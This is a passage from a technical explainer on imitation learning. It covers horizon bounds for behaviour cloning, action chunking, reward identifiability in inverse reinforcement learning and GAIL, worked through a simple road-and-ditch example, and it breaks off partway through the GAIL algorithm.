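The proof uses the squared Hellinger distance, ∫(√p − √q)², to compare distributions over whole-episode trajectories. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap.

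- The clone's loss is at most R times the probability that it disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode.
- This probability is the same whether the expert acts and the clone is compared with it or the other way round, because both are in the same states until they first disagree. This is where the argument switches from the expert's states to the clone's, and the switch adds no factor of H.
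- For a deterministic expert, the probability is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance.
- Maximum likelihood estimation keeps the squared Hellinger distance below 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The older analysis multiplied two bounds that are tight under different conditions. A clone's error rate of 1/n per step can go undetected in n demonstrations only if the mistakes are concentrated in a few rare episodes. The fraction of ruined episodes is H times the per-step error rate only if the mistakes are spread thinly over all episodes, and mistakes spread that way would have appeared about H times in the data.

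Suppose a car can never leave the ditch, and one parameter sets its probability of swerving at every time step. A hundred demonstrations of 100 steps provide 10,000 observations of this parameter, so the estimate is unlikely to be off by much more than 1/10,000. An error of that size gives an expected loss of about 0.5 steps of reward. If the policy instead has a separate parameter for each time step, each one is estimated from only 100 observations. An error of 1/100 at every step would raise the expected loss to about 37 steps of reward.

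This difference also explains the quadratic lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues, who let the policy change freely from one time step to the next. The number of possible policies then grows exponentially with H, so ln|Π| contains another factor of H. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation when the dynamics change, likewise gives shared parameters and controlled total costs as the conditions for a horizon-independent result. Nearly all neural network policies share their parameters across time steps.

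Foster and colleagues also prove that under their assumptions no algorithm can do better than about H/n for every policy class, even if it can query the expert and μ is only 1. But queries can help a lot in particular problems. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule, while the correction at the second step is easy. An offline learner has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can get the first step wrong and learn to repair the mistake at the second.

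#### Tests of the horizon effect

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning neural network experts into fresh networks of the same architecture, which makes the class realisable. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled rewards to keep the expert's average return at 1, so under the theory the horizon should have had no effect. In Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, the clone's loss was about the same at every horizon. In the Atari game BeamRider, the loss fell slightly with longer episodes, possibly because they contain more data.

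In two other tasks, bracket completion and a small driving game, the loss rose with the horizon, though only slightly in the driving game. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming harder to represent, because a measure of the size of its network weights also rose. That's plausible, but the measure is only a rough proxy for how hard the policy is to learn.

#### When the quadratic rate returns

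The next table gives their bounds for rewards between 0 and 1 per step, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. C stands for ln|Π|.

| Expert and policy class | Bound on the clone's loss |
|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | HC/n |
| Deterministic expert, separate policy for each step | H²C₁/n, with C₁ for a single step's policies |
| Stochastic expert, shared parameters | H√(C/n) |
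| Stochastic expert, where one action changes the return by at most m | m√(HC/n) + HC/n |
| Deterministic expert outside the class, best policy wrong at rate ε per step | H²(C/n + ε) |

With a stochastic expert, the number of demonstrations needed to reach a fixed loss grows with H² in the worst case, where H is the number of steps in the task. The learner has to estimate the expert's action probabilities, and small errors in them can greatly change the return on a long task. Querying the expert doesn't remove this H² growth.

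The last row probably matters most in practice. The horizon-free bound depends on the number of errors per episode, so it is useful only if the clone usually completes an episode without an error. A clone that swerves on 5% of steps has a 99.4% chance of swerving at least once in 100 steps. If the error rate per step stays fixed as tasks get longer, the error per episode grows with H, and the loss can grow with H², as Ross and Bagnell described. One would expect a fixed error rate if the network is too small to represent the expert, or if the expert can perceive things that the robot's sensors miss.

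### Imperfect experts

The guarantees so far compare the clone with whatever policy produced the data. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a harder goal. The expert has a good policy, but at each step random noise replaces its action with probability η. The learner sees only the corrupted behaviour and has to match the clean policy.

They prove that the number of demonstrations an offline learner needs in the worst case grows like (1 − η)^(−H−2), which is roughly one over the chance that a demonstration gets through H steps without corruption. At η = 5%, this factor is about 190 for 100 steps and 150 billion for 500. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in the states it visits, the number of queried episodes it needs grows only with H². These results assume that the learner knows how the noise works. Sriraman and colleagues drop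 this assumption for deterministic experts, provided the noise is not too frequent or too concentrated on particular actions.

They tested this on a small network that had to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out the intermediate steps. With a clean expert, offline cloning learned fastest. They then corrupted each token with 20% probability and made everything after the first corrupted token random. Offline cloning learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert, while their query-based method reached perfect accuracy. Standard on-policy distillation, which also trains a student on text it generates itself, failed too, so access to the expert was not enough. The query-based method differs mainly in that the student always chooses its most probable token when it generates text for the expert to label.

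This does not contradict Foster and colleagues' result that queries bring no general advantage, because they assume that the expert worth matching is the one who generated the data.

### Continuous actions

All these arguments count how often the cloned policy's action differs from the expert's, which makes sense for discrete actions such as game buttons and tokens. When the action is continuous, such as a steering angle, the clone almost never matches the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can grow exponentially with the horizon in this setting.

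A one-dimensional version of their argument goes as follows. Let x be the distance from the centre of a lane, and let it evolve as

xₜ₊₁ = ±1.05xₜ + uₜ,

where u is the steering action and the sign is fixed but unknown to the learner. The expert knows the sign and cancels any deviation at once, so the demonstrations show a car that sits at x = 0 and reveal nothing about the sign. Suppose the clone steers by some rule u = kx. Each step then multiplies its deviation by k + 1.05 or k − 1.05, depending on the sign. Whatever k is, one of these has a size of at least 1.05. In that case an initial slip of 0.001 grows to at least 0.13 after 100 steps and 17 after 200.

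This system is unstable by itself, so some difficulty is expected. The more surprising theorem concerns stable systems, where disturbances die out without control. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two such systems in two dimensions. The two experts behave identically along one axis, and the demonstrations cover only that axis. Applying no control would be safe in both systems but would imitate the experts poorly. Any smooth rule that copies the experts along the demonstrated axis makes at least one of the systems unstable along the other axis. The clone's error when deployed is then at least about 1.05^H times the best error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling.

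The theorem for stable systems applies to clones that are smooth and memoryless and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. For unstable systems the factor is 2^H, and no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can avoid it. This includes inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction.

In simulations of the stable construction, an ordinary cloned policy's error when run in the system rose during training, even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random actions outperformed every learned policy because the system damped their effects.

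#### Why the linear and exponential results are compatible

Foster and colleagues' theorem holds for any kind of action, but it is useful only if the Hellinger distance is small. Under this distance, a steering angle off by a thousandth of a degree counts as a complete disagreement. A deterministic clone with continuous actions will typically disagree at every step, which puts the distance at its maximum and makes the bound larger than any possible loss. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple example in which a learner with n noiseless samples of a smooth function can reduce its average error to about 1/n, while its probability of predicting a new value exactly remains zero.

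The same point applies to the Walker2d test. Its actions are continuous and Foster and colleagues made the expert deterministic, so their theorem guarantees little there. The flat curve still suggests that Walker2d is far from the worst case.

Rounding actions to a finite set is one way to apply the theory for discrete actions. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) does this and tries to control the rounding error. Controlling it is essential because Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bounds imply that the error can grow exponentially.

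### Chunks, delays and deliberate noise

Robots routinely learn from demonstrations with continuous actions, so something in current practice must avoid the worst case. One candidate is action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions from one observation and executes them before using the next observation.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that chunking removes the exponential growth in error if the system is stable without feedback. In the stable construction, errors grow through a feedback loop between the system and a slightly wrong policy that keeps reacting to its own errors. The policy doesn't react during a chunk, so the errors have time to die out. Fairly short chunks are enough to keep the clone's total error to at most a constant times its error on the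 expert's data, whatever the horizon. This guarantee requires the robot to execute the chunks, so it doesn't cover a policy that predicts several actions and uses only the first.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, offer a somewhat different explanation. They compare chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from k steps earlier. For smooth deterministic systems that need not be stable, they show that an ordinary clone's error can grow like 2^H, while the bound for both chunked and delayed policies is (k + 1)^(H/k). With H = 100 and k = 10, that reduces the factor from about 10³⁰ to 3 × 10¹⁰, which is still far too large to be a useful guarantee. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so the improvement can't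 come from making fewer decisions. Older observations help because they come from a time when the robot had drifted less, so they look more like the demonstrations.

In one task, people opening a drawer paused for several steps after reaching the handle. A memoryless clone can only wait with some probability at each step, while a chunked or delayed policy can learn the length of the pause.

The experiments partly support the explanation by delay. These are some of the success rates that Lazzati and colleagues report for simulated manipulation tasks:

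| Tasks | Ordinary clone | Chunked | Delayed | Random delay at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90 a fixed delay does better than chunking, but on Tool Hang it recovers only half the gain from chunking. Choosing the delay at random at each step recovers most of the rest. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy also works like an ensemble, since it has learned to predict each action from many delays.

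Chunking alone can't be relied on if the system is unstable, because errors also grow during a chunk. For smooth systems, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the actions the robot executes during demonstrations, but record the actions the expert intended. The demonstrations then show how the expert recovers from small deviations, much as Pomerleau's shifted camera images did. Some demonstrations must stay free of noise, because training only on noisy ones would leave the clone with a lasting error. In their tests on the simulated runner HalfCheetah, one round of such data did about as well as methods that go back to the expert repeatedly. Simchowitz and colleagues had already shown that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert stabilises the system and its demonstrations are spread widely enough around its usual path.

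Noise helps the learner in Zhang and colleagues' work but hurts it in Sriraman and colleagues' setting. Zhang and colleagues add noise to the motion and keep the labels clean, so each disturbance produces an example of how to recover. In Sriraman and colleagues' setting, the noise gets into the labels, which makes corrections indistinguishable from mistakes.

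## Inferring a reward from behaviour

A cloned policy has no guidance in states the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to provide it by inferring the expert's reward. The simplest version of the problem assumes unlimited data. The transition probabilities, the discount factor and the expert's policy are given, and the task is to find the reward that the expert is maximising.

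Even then, many rewards are possible. A policy π is optimal for a reward r exactly when no action improves on it in any state, that is, when A^π(s,a) ≤ 0 for every s and a. With π fixed, the advantages are linear in r, so a zero reward satisfies all these inequalities, whatever the policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out another trivial answer, rewarding only what the expert does in each state. In the road example, suppose the reward is x on the road and y in the ditch. The policy "keep; climb" is optimal whenever x ≥ y, so observing it rules out only the rewards that favour the ditch.

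In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but there's no particular reason to think the chosen reward is the one the expert had.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on the aim:

- **Doing at least as well as the expert.** This does not require the reward, or even the expert's policy.
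- **Recovering the policy.** This requires the expert's action probabilities, and two policies with the same return can have very different ones.
- **Recovering the reward.** This is necessary for predicting what the expert would do if the environment changed. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decision rules shift when the conditions they face shift, so a rule fitted to past behaviour can fail under a new policy.

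### Matching features

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng showed how to reach the expert's performance without finding its reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = w·φ, with unknown weights w. For a car, the features might record whether it has just hit something and which lane it is in. A policy's feature expectations are its expected discounted feature totals:

f(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) φ(s,a)

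The expected return is then w·f(π). If f(π) is within distance ε of the expert's feature expectations f_E, the two returns differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length 1 or less. The true weight vector is one of these, so the learner doesn't need to know it.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
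3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute an optimal policy for these weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies on the list has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. With k features, the number of iterations and the number of demonstrations needed to estimate f_E well enough both grow roughly like k log k, and neither bound depends on the number of states.

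Suppose the road example has one feature for each state-action pair, so that feature expectations are just occupancy measures. The expert's are (10, 0, 0, 0), in the order keep, swerve, stay, climb. If the first policy is "swerve; stay", its feature expectations are (0, 1, 9, 0). The best weights point along the difference, (10, −1, −9, 0), and scaling this to length 1 gives a reward of 0.74 for keeping, −0.07 for swerving, −0.67 for staying and 0 for climbing. The optimal policy for these weights always keeps on the road, so it matches the expert and the algorithm stops. The learner gets the expert's return, but its inferred reward is wrong because the true reward is 1 for both keeping and swerving.

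Abbeel and Ng note that step 2 is the same problem a support vector machine solves when it separates two groups of points. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore describes the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner's attempts so far, which seems a better description than "reward".

### Doing better than a poor expert

Feature matching also copies the expert's faults. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid this by assuming that the learner knows which direction is good for each feature. The weights are then non-negative, and they add up to one. If Vⁱ(π) is the return that policy π would earn from feature i alone, the learner solves

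v* = max_π minᵢ [Vⁱ(π) − Vⁱ(π_E)].

This is a zero-sum game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent then puts all the weight on the feature where the learner does worst relative to the expert. The learner can score 0 by playing the expert's policy, so v* is never negative. The solution earns at least v* more than the expert, whatever the true weights are.

Suppose the expert is the coin-tossing driver, and the two features are "on the road" and "not swerving". The expert's discounted totals are 5.5 and 7.25, and a feature-matching learner aims to match these totals. The solution to the game is instead to always keep, which scores 10 on both features and guarantees an improvement of at least 2.75 over the expert.

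Syed and Schapire solve the game by repeatedly computing an optimal policy for the current weights, then raising the weight of the features on which that policy does badly. The number of iterations grows only with log k. Because each Vⁱ is linear in the occupancy measure, Syed and colleagues could later write the game as one linear programme, which ran up to a hundred times faster in their tests.

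The improvement comes from prior knowledge about the features. If there is one feature per state-action pair, the features give the learner almost no information about which policies are good. All occupancy measures have the same total, so a learner that exceeds the expert on one pair must fall short on another. v* is then 0, and the learner can achieve it only by matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly.

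### Soft reinforcement learning

An exactly optimal expert reveals little about its reward, because the same choice is best under a wide range of rewards. Real experts are also inconsistent, and if an optimal agent takes two different actions in the same state, they must be exactly equal in value. Soft reinforcement learning provides a more forgiving model. The agent maximises

E Σₜ γᵗ [r(sₜ,aₜ) − α ln(π(aₜ|sₜ)/p(aₜ|sₜ))],

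where p is a fixed baseline policy and the temperature α > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the agent's own actions in a state, the penalty is α KL(π(·|s)‖p(·|s)), a reverse divergence. If p is uniform over n actions, this equals α(ln n − H), where H is the entropy of the agent's choice. The agent therefore receives a bonus for acting randomly, minus a constant.

To find the best policy, let V be the optimal soft value function and define

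Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

In each state, the agent chooses a distribution q over actions to maximise Σ_a q(a)[Q(s,a) − α ln(q(a)/p(a|s))]. Let

Z(s) = Σ_a p(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α) and π*(a|s) = p(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α)/Z(s).

Solving the second definition for Q gives Q(s,a) = α ln(π*(a|s)/p(a|s)) + α ln Z(s). Substituting this into the objective, the terms in p cancel and leave

α ln Z(s) − α KL(q‖π*(·|s)).

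The divergence is smallest, at zero, when q = π*. The optimal policy is therefore proportional to p(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α), and the value of the state is

V(s) = α ln Σ_a p(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α).

Together with the definition of Q, this is the soft Bellman equation. It has exactly one solution, because an error of δ in V shrinks to at most γδ each time we apply the equation. The optimal policy can also be written as

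π*(a|s) = p(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α).

*Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) uses this form with a general baseline, while Cao and colleagues use the entropy bonus.

As α approaches 0, the formula for V becomes an ordinary maximum over actions and the agent becomes an ordinary optimiser. As α grows, the policy approaches p. At intermediate values of α, the policy gives some probability to every action that p allows, and the more reward a mistake loses, the rarer it is.

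In the road example with a uniform baseline, the car can reach the same two states from either the road or the ditch, so V(road) − V(ditch) = 1. The probability that it keeps to the road when on it, or climbs out when in the ditch, is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.9/α)), which is 71% at α = 1, 86% at α = 0.5 and 99.99% at α = 0.1.

### Maximum causal entropy

Many policies can share the same feature expectations. Brian Ziebart's rule for choosing among them is to take the one with the highest causal entropy,

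H(π) = E Σₜ γᵗ [−ln π(aₜ|sₜ)],

which counts how random the agent's choices are, given the state in which it makes each one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes the result as the least biased explanation of the data.

Suppose an expert at the wheel spends 7.4 of its 10 discounted steps on the road, and time on the road is the only feature. These three policies all match it:

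| Probability of keeping | Probability of climbing | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0% | 1.2 |
| 61% | 100% | 5.0 |
| 71% | 71% | 6.0 |

The last policy has the highest causal entropy of all the policies that match. It is also the soft-optimal policy from the previous example at α = 1, for a reason that Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain. To maximise entropy subject to f(π) = f_E, attach a multiplier θᵢ to each feature and maximise

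H(π) + θ·(f(π) − f_E).

For fixed θ, the term θ·f_E is constant, so the remaining problem is soft reinforcement learning with reward θ·φ, temperature 1 and a uniform baseline. The multipliers that enforce the constraint therefore act as reward weights. An algorithm can find them by repeatedly solving the soft problem, comparing the resulting features with the expert's, and raising the weight of any feature that the expert has more of. In this example, it would settle on a weight of 1 for time on the road.

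Gleave and Toyer show that these updates also increase the likelihood of the expert's actions. Maximum causal entropy is thus a kind of behaviour cloning in which the policy must be soft-optimal for some reward of the assumed form. This restriction links the policy's choices in different states, which plain cloning treats separately. The result also suggests maximising the same likelihood when the reward is a neural network rather than a weighted sum, although the feature-matching argument no longer applies in that case.

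The word "causal" matters when the environment is random. Ziebart's earlier method gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its return. This is correct in deterministic environments, but in random ones it is wrong even after multiplying by the transition probabilities, because it treats random outcomes as if the agent could choose them. Suppose a safe route has a return of 0, while a shortcut returns 10 with probability 1% and −10 otherwise. The shortcut's expected return is −9.8, so a soft-optimal agent at α = 1 takes it about once in 18,000 attempts. The trajectory formula gives the shortcut's good outcome a weight of 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220, against 1 for the safe route, and so predicts that the agent takes the shortcut more than 99% of the time.

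Maximum entropy is a rule for breaking ties, and the tie may result from crude features. If the expert was the driver who keeps 96% of the time and never climbs, the method returns a policy that swerves seven times as often. With one feature per state-action pair, matching alone would have determined the policy in both states.

### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward never affect behaviour. Given any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential, we can add

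F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each transition. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The total added over the first T steps is

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As T grows, the first term on the right vanishes. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every trajectory from s₀ by exactly Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The ranking of policies stays the same, and since the KL penalty does not involve the reward, so does the soft-optimal policy. Both V(s) and Q(s,a) fall by Φ(s), and their difference is unchanged.

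Ng and colleagues wanted a safe way to give a learner hints. Klassen's slides on their work, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. If the reward had been based on a potential, the cyclist would have lost as much by riding away from the goal as it gained by riding towards it.

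Ng and colleagues also proved that if nothing is known about the environment, potential shaping is the only kind of added reward guaranteed not to change which policies are optimal. Shaping can still change how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora (2011) proved that for several common algorithms it has the same effect on the updates as adding Φ to the learner's initial Q-values.

### How far the policy determines the reward

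Suppose we know the expert's entire policy π, including its action probabilities in every state, and know that it is soft-optimal for some reward at a known temperature α. Cao and colleagues describe every reward that fits. Pick any function v of the state and set

r(s,a) = α ln(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

For this reward, π is soft-optimal and v is the soft value function. To check, suppose that V = v. Then Q(s,a) = α ln(π(a|s)/p(a|s)) + v(s), and the right side of the soft Bellman equation is

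α ln Σ_a π(a|s) exp(v(s)/α) = v(s),

since the probabilities add up to one. So v solves the equation, and the equation has only one solution. The policy formula then gives back π.

Conversely, rearranging the policy formula shows that every reward consistent with the policy has this form, with v as that reward's soft value function. Two such rewards differ only by potential shaping. Knowing the policy completely therefore determines the reward only up to one free number per state, and more data from the same environment cannot narrow it down. Setting v = 0 gives the coherent reward, which can be computed without knowing the transitions.

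The economists Magnac and Thesmar reached an equivalent result before *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* did. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), they proved it in 2002 for models of how people make sequences of choices. Two further ambiguities arise in practice. If α is unknown, doubling both the reward and α gives the same policy. And as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states, the reward can take any value wherever the expert never goes.

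### Two rewards for one driver

The following two rewards for the road example differ by a potential of 1 on the road and 0 in the ditch.

| State | Action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| road | keep | 1 | 0.9 |
| road | swerve | 1 | 0 |
| ditch | stay | 0 | 0 |
| ditch | climb | 0 | 0.9 |

Reward A is the original reward, given for being on the road. Reward B is given for keeping and climbing. At α = 1 with a uniform baseline, both rewards produce a driver who keeps 71% of the time and climbs 71% of the time, so nobody watching could tell which reward the driver has.

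Now suppose the ditch fills with mud. A car that tries to climb out slides back, but if it stays put, a tow truck returns it to the road. The soft-optimal driver now stays put 71% of the time under reward A but still tries to climb 71% of the time under reward B. The difference is larger for an ordinary optimiser. With reward B, it values endless climbing at 9 and waiting for the truck at 8.1, so it keeps trying to climb forever. Measured by reward A, this behaviour earns 0 from the ditch, whereas waiting would have earned 9.

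This is consistent with the shaping theorem. If reward B gave 0.9 for *arriving* on the road, it would agree with reward A in the mud too, because the telescoping proof holds for any transitions. Writing the reward as a function of state and action alone builds the old transitions into it. In the original environment, climbing and arriving on the road always happen together, so we can't tell from the demonstrations which one is rewarded.

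### Demonstrations from a second environment

Cao and colleagues prove that if two experts have the same reward but face different transitions or discount factors, their policies usually determine the reward up to an added constant. A single policy is consistent with any value function, given a suitable reward. Requiring the reward to be the same for both experts gives one linear equation per state-action pair. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the exact condition: with |S| states, the equations must have rank 2|S| − 1, which leaves only the constant undetermined.

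*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this can fail in terms of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second make the same change to it, and that change does more than add a constant.

In the road example, observing a less patient driver is enough to tell the two rewards apart. With a discount factor of 0.5 and the original transitions, a driver with reward A keeps 62% of the time, while one with reward B still keeps 71% of the time. But the environments have to differ enough for the effect to be measurable. If the second driver's discount factor were 0.89, the two predictions would differ by only 0.2 percentage points, and telling them apart would take roughly 200,000 observed decisions. Cao and colleagues make the general point that when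 the linear equations are nearly degenerate, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

Finding a second environment may be impractical, but one can be enough if we assume that the reward depends only on the state. For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues show that the demonstrations then determine the reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked if different actions from a single state can lead to them, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The road and the ditch are linked because a car on the road can reach either in one step. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state rules out reward B, and the demonstrations yield reward A, plus or minus a constant.

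The data can sometimes refute the assumption that the reward is state-only. In this example, a state-only reward implies that the driver climbs exactly as often as it keeps, so a driver that keeps 96% of the time and never climbs cannot have one. However, a driver with reward B passes this test because it behaves exactly like a driver with reward A.

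## Inverse reinforcement learning as occupancy matching

Rewards A and B both explain the driver's behaviour, and watching the driver for longer cannot distinguish them. This may not matter if we only want a policy that behaves like the expert's, because optimising either reward produces the same behaviour. Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a reward and then optimising it yields the policy that minimises a distance between its occupancy measure and the expert's, minus its entropy. The distance depends on how the inference step penalises or restricts candidate rewards.

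### From two steps to one

Ho and Ermon work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Given a cost c(s,a), the optimisation step finds the policy that minimises

−H(π) + E_π[c],

where E_π[c] is the expected discounted total cost and H(π) is the causal entropy. This is soft reinforcement learning at temperature 1 with a uniform baseline. The inference step comes before it and looks for a cost function that is low for the expert and high for other policies:

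maximise over c: −ψ(c) + min_π {−H(π) + E_π[c]} − E_E[c]

The last term is the expert's expected cost. The convex regulariser ψ penalises some cost functions more than others. This matters because Ho and Ermon allow c to be any function of state and action, and such a large class can easily overfit a finite set of demonstrations.

The next move is to replace the policy by its occupancy measure. The expected cost becomes Σ ρ(s,a)c(s,a), which is linear in ρ, and the entropy becomes

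H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s,a) ln[ρ(s,a)/ρ(s)].

This function is strictly concave, so the average of two different occupancy measures has more entropy than the two have on average. Ho and Ermon's proof relies on the one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures, which fails in unvisited states, but strict concavity still holds. The two entropy values could be equal only if the policies that produce the measures agreed in every state that both visit. Such policies start in the same states, choose actions there in the same way and reach the same next states, so their occupancy measures are equal.

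Both steps now involve a single function:

L(ρ,c) = −H(ρ) − ψ(c) + Σ c(s,a)[ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)]

1. The inference step chooses the cost c̃ that maximises min_ρ L(ρ,c).
2. The optimisation step chooses the ρ that minimises L(ρ,c̃).
3. L is convex in ρ and concave in c, and the occupancy measures form a closed, bounded, convex set. The order of the minimum and the maximum therefore makes no difference, and any ρ that minimises max_c L(ρ,c) also minimises L(ρ,c̃).
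4. By strict convexity, L(ρ,c̃) has only one minimiser, so the two-step procedure and the direct problem give the same ρ.

In the direct problem, the maximum over c for a fixed ρ is −H(ρ) plus

ψ\*(ρ − ρ_E) = max_c {Σ c(s,a)[ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)] − ψ(c)}.

The function ψ\* is the convex conjugate of ψ. Inferring a cost and then optimising it therefore gives the policy that minimises

ψ\*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π).

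For instance, if ψ is half the sum of the squared costs, then ψ\* is half the sum of the squared differences between the two occupancy measures.

### Costs as multipliers

The case with no regulariser has a more direct proof. Consider the problem of minimising −H(ρ) over all occupancy measures, subject to ρ(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) for every pair. As a search problem this is trivial, because only ρ_E satisfies the constraints. Its Lagrangian is more interesting. Attaching a multiplier c(s,a) to each constraint gives

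L(ρ,c) = −H(ρ) + Σ c(s,a)[ρ(s,a) − ρ_E(s,a)].

The dual problem is to maximise min_ρ L(ρ,c) over the costs c, which are the multipliers. This is the inference step with ψ = 0.

Let c̃ be an optimal cost. The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so the dual and the original problem have the same optimal value, which gives min_ρ L(ρ,c̃) = −H(ρ_E). At ρ = ρ_E the constraint term vanishes, so L(ρ_E,c̃) is also −H(ρ_E), and ρ_E is a minimiser. The minimiser is unique because of strict convexity. The optimisation step minimises this function, so its policy has the expert's occupancy measure.

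Ho and Ermon conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is a dual of occupancy matching. Older algorithms, which alternate between solving a reinforcement learning problem and adjusting the reward, are a form of dual ascent. They are slow because they must solve a new reinforcement learning problem for each adjustment.

Duality also gives another view of potential shaping. Every occupancy measure already satisfies one flow equation per state, so the matching constraints are partly redundant and don't determine their multipliers uniquely. One number per state remains free, and that number is the potential. For the driver who keeps and climbs 71% of the time, rewards A and B are both optimal multipliers.

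The proof assumes that an optimal cost exists, but none exists for the expert who always keeps, because a soft-optimal driver has some chance of swerving under any finite reward. If keeping and climbing earn x and the other actions earn nothing, the driver keeps 99% of the time at x = 4.6 and 99.99% of the time at x = 9.2. Without a regulariser, inference would keep raising x without limit.

### Why exact matching fails on finite data

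The learner has only a sample of the expert's visits, not ρ_E itself. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment most state-action pairs never appear in the sample. Exact matching would prevent the learner from visiting those pairs, even though they may be missing only because there is too little data. Four of their demonstrations for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, together contain about 200 points in an 11-dimensional state space.

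The sampled counts may not match the occupancy measure of any policy. Suppose a gust of wind pushes a car into the left or right lane with equal probability, and six of ten demonstrations end up on the left and four on the right. No policy can reproduce that ratio, so the constrained problem has no solution. Exact matching is also computationally difficult because it needs a constraint for every state-action pair.

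A regulariser softens the constraints. The main choices are:

| Allowed or favoured costs | Resulting distance ψ\* | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Any cost, no penalty | 0 if the measures are equal, otherwise infinite | Exact matching |
| Weighted sums of features, with a weight vector of length at most 1 | Euclidean distance between feature expectations | Abbeel and Ng |
| Averages of features, with non-negative weights | Largest excess cost on any single feature | Syed and Schapire |
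| Negative costs, with a penalty that depends on the expert's data | Jensen–Shannon divergence | GAIL |

The two feature-based methods scale well because they compare only a few feature totals. But if no combination of the features explains the expert's behavior, a learner can match or beat the expert on every feature and still behave quite differently.

### A classifier as the cost function

Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), allows any negative cost function. It sets

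ψ(c) = Σ ρ_E(s,a) g(c(s,a)), where g(x) = −x − ln(1 − eˣ).

The penalty g is smallest at x = −ln 2 and grows without limit as x approaches 0, so it discourages cost functions that assign high costs to the expert's actions.

To find the conjugate, we can maximise over the cost of each pair separately. Two terms in ρ_E c cancel, which leaves

ρ c + ρ_E ln(1 − eᶜ).

Writing D = eᶜ, a number between 0 and 1, turns this into

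ρ ln D + ρ_E ln(1 − D).

This is the usual training objective for a classifier, called the discriminator, that estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. The cost of a pair is ln D. (Many later papers define D as the probability that the pair came from the expert.) The best possible discriminator is D = ρ/(ρ + ρ_E). With this D and normalised occupancy measures, the total is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus a constant. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from the two distributions to their midpoint, and it lies between 0 and ln 2.

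GAIL never solves the inference problem to completion. It alternates small steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator by one gradient step, so that D rises on the learner's pairs and falls on the expert's.
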